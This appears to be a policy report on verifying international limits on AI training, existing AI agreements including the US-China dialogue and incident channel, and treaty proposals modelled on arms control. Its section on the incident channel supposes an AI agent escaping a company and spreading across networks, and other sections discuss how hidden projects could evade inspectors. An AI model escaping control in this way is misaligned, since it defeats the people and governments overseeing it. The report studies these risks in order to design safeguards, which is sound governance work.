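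Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification, alongside the three kinds of device. Each layer could in principle detect a violation by itself. If three layers each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violator would have about a 6 percent chance of escaping all three. But the failures may be related, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three layers that depend on people. Those are the only layers available soon, and teams may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

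Developers could also promise to release only models that have passed tests by a shared body, such as a network of government AI institutes. The testers would first need to know that they have the right model. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one taken from the version in use, and run the tests on hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart considered this problem nearly solved in theory for simple tests but doubted that existing chips were secure enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

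The content of the tests is a bigger problem than their security. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's results considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. So even if a shared body confirmed that a model had passed the agreed tests, governments might still disagree about whether to release it.

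### Small and scattered projects

Sceptics doubt that inspectors would find small, hidden projects, and Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree about hidden chips. They expect that inspectors can still track new chips and control known data centres as limits fall, but that finding hidden chips will become infeasible. They could not rule out a government concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. In the worked example, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in 290 days. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites.

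Supporters reply that a hidden stock of chips couldn't easily grow once inspectors tracked new ones at the factory. Hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult because they would draw about 100 megawatts and someone would have to build and maintain the site. Whistleblowers and sales records could expose a project that satellites missed, and a project spread across many sites might involve more people who could report it.

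These replies are more convincing for a high limit than for a low one. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes a huge data centre or many months, whereas thousands of organisations could carry out a run of 10²⁴. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Low limits are therefore the hardest to check, although they would leave the most room for error about where the danger begins.

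### Secret military work

A government might refuse to let inspectors into its military computing sites. If the agreement exempted those sites, the government could move a forbidden project there. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Checks could reveal less about a site if a secure computer examined its records and reported only whether it had followed the rules. For suspected secret sites, Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge the host country had agreed to, and short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even for people acting on orders. A determined government could still refuse to let inspectors in, but other states could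 treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and their intelligence agencies would be watching such sites anyway.

### Research that leaves little trace

A ban on research would be the hardest promise to check. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find all computing clusters of that size. A limit on training does not stop such research, which can produce better algorithms that weaken the limit.

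He nevertheless lists 28 ways to make a ban easier to check. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could scan a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Researchers would also struggle to finish forbidden work unnoticed, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need more chips.

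Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the AI frontier. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw, but he calls this figure speculative. It also depends on the research still requiring people. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator could run many copies, which inspectors could not interview and the threat of prison would not deter. However, Scher notes that monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

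### How good does checking have to be?

No set of methods will catch every violation, but an agreement could still work if cheating took long enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. A run that would normally take three months would take at least 25 years.

Better algorithms would shorten the 25-year delay considerably. If the computing needed still fell by two-thirds each year, a violator could wait three years, until the job took 1/27 as much computing, and then finish it in about 11 months, for a total of about four years. Slowing research on algorithms would lengthen the delay, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict that research as well as chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that checks can hold back a given AI ability indefinitely, and think governments should use the time to build defences against it.

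## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

No international agreement yet limits how capable an AI system may be. Governments have adopted one treaty on AI and human rights, issued a series of declarations and set up two United Nations bodies. Since September 2026, the United States and China have also had an arrangement to discuss AI and warn each other of incidents.

| Agreement | Who is in | Is it binding? | What it asks | What follows a breach |
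|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed by the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and about a dozen others | Only on states that ratify, once five have | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use | Members discuss it |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Nothing |
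| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | Spread AI's benefits more widely | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | Nothing of any state | Not applicable |
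| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | No | Exchange views, and set up a way to report incidents | Not stated |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The two governments, by the American account | No | Keep humans involved in major military actions | Not stated |

The European Union's AI law is binding and goes further than anything in the table, but it is legislation within one bloc rather than an agreement between rivals.

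### The only treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join promise that AI systems will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, someone harmed by an automated decision should be able to learn enough about it to contest it. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened.

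The convention's exemptions matter more here than its duties. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore place few limits on a company that trained an extremely dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory. For private companies, states may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". Members report on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation.

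China has not signed the convention. The United States signed it under President Biden, but ratification is unlikely because his successor is hostile to international rules on AI. In Barrett's terms, the convention has modest participation and almost no depth on catastrophic risks.

### Four summits

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both signed it, but it committed them to little beyond research and further meetings.

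The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a limit on AI development, though the commitment came from companies. Sixteen developers, including one from China, said they would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company for changing them. Governments said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They did not agree on any there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The United States did sign the declaration at the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which was mostly about access to AI and voluntary cooperation.

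The AI summits have gained signatures as their focus moved away from catastrophic risk. One lasting result is the AI safety institutes that several countries founded around the time of the first two summits. These institutes would be the obvious bodies to run shared tests if governments ever wanted such tests.

### The United Nations and China's world body

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and must produce a yearly summary of the evidence, which may inform policy but may not recommend any. Governments and others then discuss AI at the Dialogue, and its two chairs write a summary that no state has to accept. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

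The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could still be useful in the way the climate panel has been, though it would not settle the harder question of who should hold back.

China has called for more international cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. The plan focused mainly on helping developing countries use AI and on common standards, and did not offer laboratory inspections. President Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that is behind in a race has less to lose from a general call for rules, so these speeches are weak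 evidence of what China would accept, although other governments can try to hold China to them.

### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

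The talks resumed under President Trump, when the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington a view of China's advances and weaknesses. That is a reason to talk even without any hope of an agreement, and Beijing presumably sees the same benefit.

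In September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The US and Chinese teams discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit ended with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and establish a channel for incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

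| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | They "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's text doesn't use the term. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that doesn't exist yet, so by their definition a channel for "SI incidents" would cover no current system. A treaty would need a definition that is the same in both languages.

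AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list. The US and Chinese militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026), but it quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable.

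Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods is a modest aim, but it would help with any later agreement, because governments can't rely on each other's tests until they know how the tests work.

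On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rule covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi told him that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two positions are closer than Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. It presents them as opposites, but Trump objected to worldwide rules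 and Xi, on this occasion, asked for coordination between two governments.

The most specific result came out the next day, and only from one side. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

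- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first promise would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last would allow AI to choose every target once a person had started the operation. None of the promises defines being involved, so an officer who approved a hundred computer-chosen targets in ten minutes, with six seconds for each, might count as involved.

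Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement. Such accounts leave things out, and Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with an agreement. But in 2024 China published the understanding on nuclear weapons, so its silence this time is a reason for caution. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain on military AI, China and the United States both declined to join a declaration that 35 other countries supported. Until China confirms the new understanding, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

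Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chip restrictions and safety talks can coexist, as arms races and arms control did in the Cold War. But they conflict if China concludes that Washington wants safety measures mainly to stay ahead. The restrictions also push China to make its own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to track than chips from today's few suppliers.

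### A channel with no instructions

The American statement doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

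Three hypothetical cases show why the definition matters. An AI agent might escape from an American company and spread through Chinese networks. Criminals might use a freely available Chinese model to attack an American power grid. Or a laboratory might discover in testing that its unreleased model can design a new pathogen. The first two directly threaten another country's security. The third might be the most important to know about, but it is also the one a government would most want to keep secret.

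Suppose that admitting an incident would do a government 5 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while having the other side mistake it for an attack would do 100. The government should send an alert if it thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 5 percent. The chance could easily be that high for the escaped agent, but not for the pathogen test, which the other side would never see. If the two governments followed only their own interests, the channel would therefore mostly carry news of things the receiver was about to notice anyway. That could still prevent a war, but it would give little warning of dangers building up inside laboratories. For those, governments would need a duty to report and some way to check.

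Agreements on older hotlines were more detailed. The 1963 memorandum setting up the Washington-Moscow link specified the equipment and the cable route, and in 1987 the two governments added centres staffed around the clock. China has sometimes left such lines unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

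Still, the channel would begin to fill a gap in emergency response. *Global Governance of AI*, by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, mapped existing efforts before the September deal and found none on emergency response or compliance, and the compliance gap remains. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Pressure to go further

Some people who build frontier AI have asked for more than their governments have offered. In 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints the statement in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*.

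They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore asked the United States to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

The statement calls for the means to have a pause, such as the checks on chips and training described in the last section, but not for a pause itself. That makes it easier to sign, and also easier for a government to accept in principle and then neglect. A slowdown at the frontier would hurt the signatories' own employers most, which is a reason to doubt that companies simply want rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

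In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing some of their development, and company heads briefed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Amodei was still concerned that Chinese companies could pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

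Xi has voiced some of the same concern in public. According to ABC News, he said at the September summit that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep its development under human control. He brought up human control again in Shenzhen. These remarks do not commit his government to anything or show how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be, which restraint depends on in the race models.

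## Which features of older agreements carry over to AI and other new risks?

If governments want to go beyond talks on AI, they will probably borrow from older treaties. A feature of a treaty carries over to a new risk only if the condition that made it work also holds for that risk. Trade limits helped the ozone agreement because its members dominated the market and lost little by refusing to trade with outsiders. Such limits would do little against a danger that a country could create with goods it already had.

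Mirror-image organisms and solar geoengineering are useful comparisons with AI when applying this test, because governments could still agree on rules before anyone makes such an organism or tries to cool the planet.

### Mirror-image organisms

Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, warn that such a bacterium could cause pandemics, devastate crops and disrupt whole ecosystems. Most existing antibiotics would not work against it, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror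 biology and mirror life* (2026).

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including the United States and China, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless new evidence shows them to be safe. Some researchers who once hoped to make mirror bacteria now agree. They would give up little, because the bacteria would mainly be useful for producing mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without bacteria.

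In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues thought mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, though a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might create them sooner. They also said AI could help. AI has advanced a lot since then, so ten years may be too long an estimate.

No treaty specifically forbids work towards living mirror cells. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* was disappointed that one did not follow immediately. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Some would ban building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that some scientists have an interest in keeping their own research legal, so governments should not leave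 the decision to scientists alone.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere. It would not remove greenhouse gases, so temperatures could rise sharply if a large programme suddenly stopped. It might also change rainfall and harm food supplies far from the country that did the spraying.

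Governments considered a Swiss proposal for a resolution on solar geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024. African countries wanted a worldwide arrangement for not using the technology. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed even a joint effort to gather information, arguing that it put policy before science, according to *African Countries Call for the Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering* by the campaign group Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. By the end, the proposal had been reduced to a voluntary collection of existing research. According to Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024), governments could not agree on that either, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

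Accounts differ on who forced the withdrawal. An editorial in The Guardian credits African opposition, while Mulugetta and colleagues, writing for Project Syndicate, point to the United States, Saudi Arabia and Japan. Since the talks required consensus, either group could have blocked the text.

Mulugetta and colleagues want a strict ban like those on chemical weapons and human cloning. The chemical weapons ban is the better precedent, because the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Members of the biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to hold off on geoengineering, but that decision isn't binding and the United States never joined the convention.

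### Seven features and three risks

The table applies the test to all three cases.

| Feature, and when it works | AI | Mirror-image organisms | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel: experts can get the evidence, and governments trust them | Partly: companies hold much of the evidence, and it dates quickly | Yes: experts from rival countries already agree on the main danger | Partly: most of the science is public, but governments dispute who should assess it |
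| Inspections: the activity needs something scarce and traceable | Partly: large training runs need many advanced chips, but much research doesn't | Mostly no: the work could fit in an ordinary laboratory | Hardly needed: satellites and aircraft could detect spraying on a large scale |
| Trade limits on outsiders: members control something outsiders need | Yes, for now: very few countries can make advanced chips | Partly: suppliers could refuse some special materials, but a project would need little of them | No: aircraft and sulphur are on sale almost everywhere |
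| Payments and shared benefits: they are worth more than what a state gives up | Partly: they might satisfy countries that are far behind, but not the leaders | Yes: laboratories would give up so little that small payments would do | Partly: help with heat and drought would reduce the temptation, but it is expensive |
| Technical annex: members share an aim, and experts can define the details | Partly: experts can update definitions, but changing the training limit reopens the main bargain | Yes: members could list forbidden steps once scientists agree on them | Not yet: governments don't share an aim |
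| Incident hotline: a quick warning can prevent harm or a mistaken response | Partly: it suits incidents that cross borders better than dangers inside a laboratory | Mostly no: after an escape, a warning would probably come too late | Partly: notice of a small test could prevent false accusations after a drought |
| Outright ban: states expect to gain little from what they give up | Not for advanced AI in general, but perhaps for narrow uses such as launching nuclear weapons | Yes: the benefits are few, and the danger would reach whoever made the organism | Partly: most governments have no plans to use it, but one facing extreme heat might |

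Mirror organisms are the best candidate for a ban, although inspectors would struggle to enforce one. The ban on biological weapons has the same weakness, and the Soviet Union violated that ban because it thought the weapons were useful. A government would have less reason to want mirror organisms, which could destroy its own harvests. The greater worry may be a reckless laboratory or a group that wants to cause a catastrophe. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore recommend that public and private funders refuse to fund work on creating mirror organisms. This would help only if nearly all the large funders joined, since researchers could otherwise turn to the others.

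Payments vary more in value between countries than any other feature. Suppose two states each value winning the race to advanced AI at 100, and one has a 50 percent chance of winning while the other has a 3 percent chance. Shared benefits worth 5 would persuade the weaker state to give up, but the stronger one would need more than 50. The political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". It suggests that sharing AI could keep most countries out of the race, but the leaders would need another reason to stop, such as fear of what they might build.

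### What the AI proposals borrow

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI and sorted them into seven models.

| Model | Common precedent | What a version for AI might do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | The climate panel, IPCC | Report on AI's abilities and risks | Experts disagree, and companies control the data |
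| Build political consensus | The G20 | Agree on norms | Wide membership may produce a weak agreement |
| Coordinate rules | The UN aviation agency | Certify that each country regulates AI properly | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforce limits | The nuclear agency, IAEA | Inspect data centres and restrict training | Governments may not accept such close oversight |
| Respond to emergencies | The Financial Stability Board | Warn of incidents and coordinate the response | The response may come too late |
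| Do research together | The physics laboratory CERN | Develop safe AI in one shared project | Secrets may leak, and companies may lose safety staff |
| Share benefits | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Give poorer countries access to AI | Dangerous abilities may spread too |

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI follows the first model, and the US-China incident channel is a small start on emergency response. Neither required a government to give anything up. Enforcement, one of the most popular models among researchers, would require the most from governments.

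Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers could use more than a set amount of computing to train a model only while they passed audits. National AI safety institutes would examine the models, and private auditors would check each company's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to pause the project. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each customer used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

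Much of this comes from the regulation of nuclear power. The American regulator aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know a lot about how reactors fail, but nobody can yet do the same for an advanced AI model. A poor score on a biology test gives some reassurance about a model, but a model that scores well can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. A government could therefore dispute almost any result that would stop its leading company.

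Each institute might also have to judge its own country's companies, because governments are unlikely to give foreign testers full access to their countries' best models. An American institute would face great pressure not to pause an American model while Chinese developers continued their work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspections could reduce suspicion, and such inspections seem more necessary than their proposal implies.

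Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, based mainly on arms control. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Members would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, and would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips to declared sites.

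The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could admit other governments later. A technical body would run the system day to day. Its director could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues also borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse that treaty's voting rule, which favours the country requesting an inspection. In their draft, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would still have their intelligence agencies and the technical body's data, but this veto would make challenge inspections much less useful.

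Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues defend such attacks as self-defence, but the United Nations Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far it extends to threats that have not yet become attacks. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never joined it. And if that country had nuclear weapons, attacking it to prevent one catastrophe could start another. The case for carrying over sanctions and chip controls from older agreements is much stronger than the case for carrying over such attacks.

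### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

Critics say nuclear treaties are a poor model for AI because AI has many uses, private companies build it, anyone can copy it cheaply and it changes quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

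AI's many uses are a strong objection to limiting AI in general, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and inspectors deal with this by controlling uranium and plutonium. They can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but no comparable measurement can show whether a large training run will produce a better medical assistant or a dangerous tool for designing weapons, and the same model might be both.

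Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection. In the United States, slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site, and inspectors work full-time at privately owned nuclear plants. A government could also place inspectors in AI companies.

The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. If guards stop 99 out of 100 attempts to steal a little plutonium, the thief may not have enough for a bomb, but a single successful theft of an AI model gives the thief the whole model and as many copies as there are computers to run it. Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement should therefore prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. However, they counted 50 to 100 models above their proposed limit by mid-2025, and many had already been released for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them.

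The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency supports the worry about speed. The agency took four years after its founding to adopt its first inspection system, and another 36 to gain the wider powers it has now. Governments might build an AI agency faster because they can copy much of the nuclear agency's design, but they would still need to agree on what it should enforce.

Some critics add that Hiroshima convinced everyone of the danger of nuclear weapons, and that nothing has done the same for AI. But Hiroshima didn't lead quickly to an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would lock in America's lead. The two governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become able to destroy the other. An AI limit set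 at a level that only the leading country had reached would meet the same objection. A limit below what the leading country and its rival have both already achieved, as Scher and colleagues propose, would be easier to present as fair.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the Cold War to argue for a new détente between the United States and China. The two governments have since set up an AI dialogue, a small step in that direction. But American and Soviet leaders turned to arms control after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both, and no AI incident has yet had a comparable effect on the American and Chinese presidents, at least in public.

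### Are two states enough?

The United States and China could reach an agreement much faster between themselves than with 190 other governments. They also have the most advanced AI, so a treaty without them would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about other countries, one of those would probably catch up within a couple of years.

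An agreement between the two would therefore gain time but not solve the problem. They would also need some help from the start, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips or materials that the leading developers depend on. Including Taiwan would be delicate because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

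Other countries have a claim to take part even if they have no advanced AI and supply nothing for it. An AI catastrophe could kill their citizens too, and they have less to gain from the race than the leading countries do. A pause would also harm them if it delayed new medicines. The African countries in Nairobi were in a similar position, because geoengineering by others might harm them. An agreement that needed only the two leading powers would have given them no vote.

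Inviting everyone does not by itself give poorer countries influence. Maas and Villalobos cite research on a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite people from poorer countries but don't give them the resources to affect the outcome. And if every country had a veto, talks could fail as those in Nairobi did.

Wasil and colleagues note that security agreements often give more power to technically advanced states while reserving some seats for each region, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency does. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise. The two leading powers could agree on limits first and then open the agreement to all countries. Other members could have seats on the council, access to its evidence and a say in when to loosen the limits. The two powers would probably resist sharing that decision, but it matters most to countries that would bear the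 risk if the limits ended too soon.

Scientists have laid some of the groundwork. In 2024, prominent researchers from China and the West called for an international body to help countries coordinate their AI safety rules, which could make market access depend on meeting common standards. Gardels reprints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The researchers could not commit their governments, but their statement suggests that trade limits on outsiders need not be only an American idea.

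### Objections to strict limits

The most obvious drawback of a strict limit is losing whatever benefits better AI would have provided. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But general models might speed up research in ways that specialised ones can't, and the draft would prevent developers from building better general models.

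Whether the limit does more good than harm depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each year of delay causes 0.2 percent of the people now alive to die because cures arrive later. Suppose also that five years of safety research would lower the risk of human extinction by 3 percentage points, and five more years would lower it by another half a point.

| Period | Share of living people who die because of the delay | Share saved on average by the lower risk |
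|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 1% | 0.5% |

On these numbers, only the first five years would benefit people now alive, though the second five might still be worthwhile for future generations. Scher and colleagues concede that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but fear it might not be enough. Their case for decades depends on safety research being slow and difficult, which nobody can yet establish.

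Another objection is that a limit rewards cheats. When honest developers stop, a secret project has less competition and could gain a decisive lead. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, so there is some reason to expect that large secret projects would be discovered, but less reason to expect this of small ones. A government that believed it would lose control of superintelligence would also have little reason to build it in secret, but one that thought it could stay in control might try.

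Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would make cheating much harder, because a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to let members keep their chips so that people could go on using AI. Members give up less under this limit, but one that broke the agreement could quickly start a forbidden training run.

Strict limits could also concentrate power dangerously. Governments would track chips, monitor researchers and decide who could train large models. Maas and Villalobos cite the argument that central control over advanced AI would favour already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal their models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, two governments could veto the technical body's decisions, and members could use force to stop forbidden projects. A government might use the same powers against political opponents or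 to hold back economic rivals.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence and hold unrivalled power. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. If it is far off, the new powers would do harm for years while preventing little. In either case, the draft's safeguards against abuse by the United States and China are weak, because neither government could be found to have misused its powers without its own consent. An outside court or a wider council could make such a finding without that consent, but both governments would first have to accept its authority.
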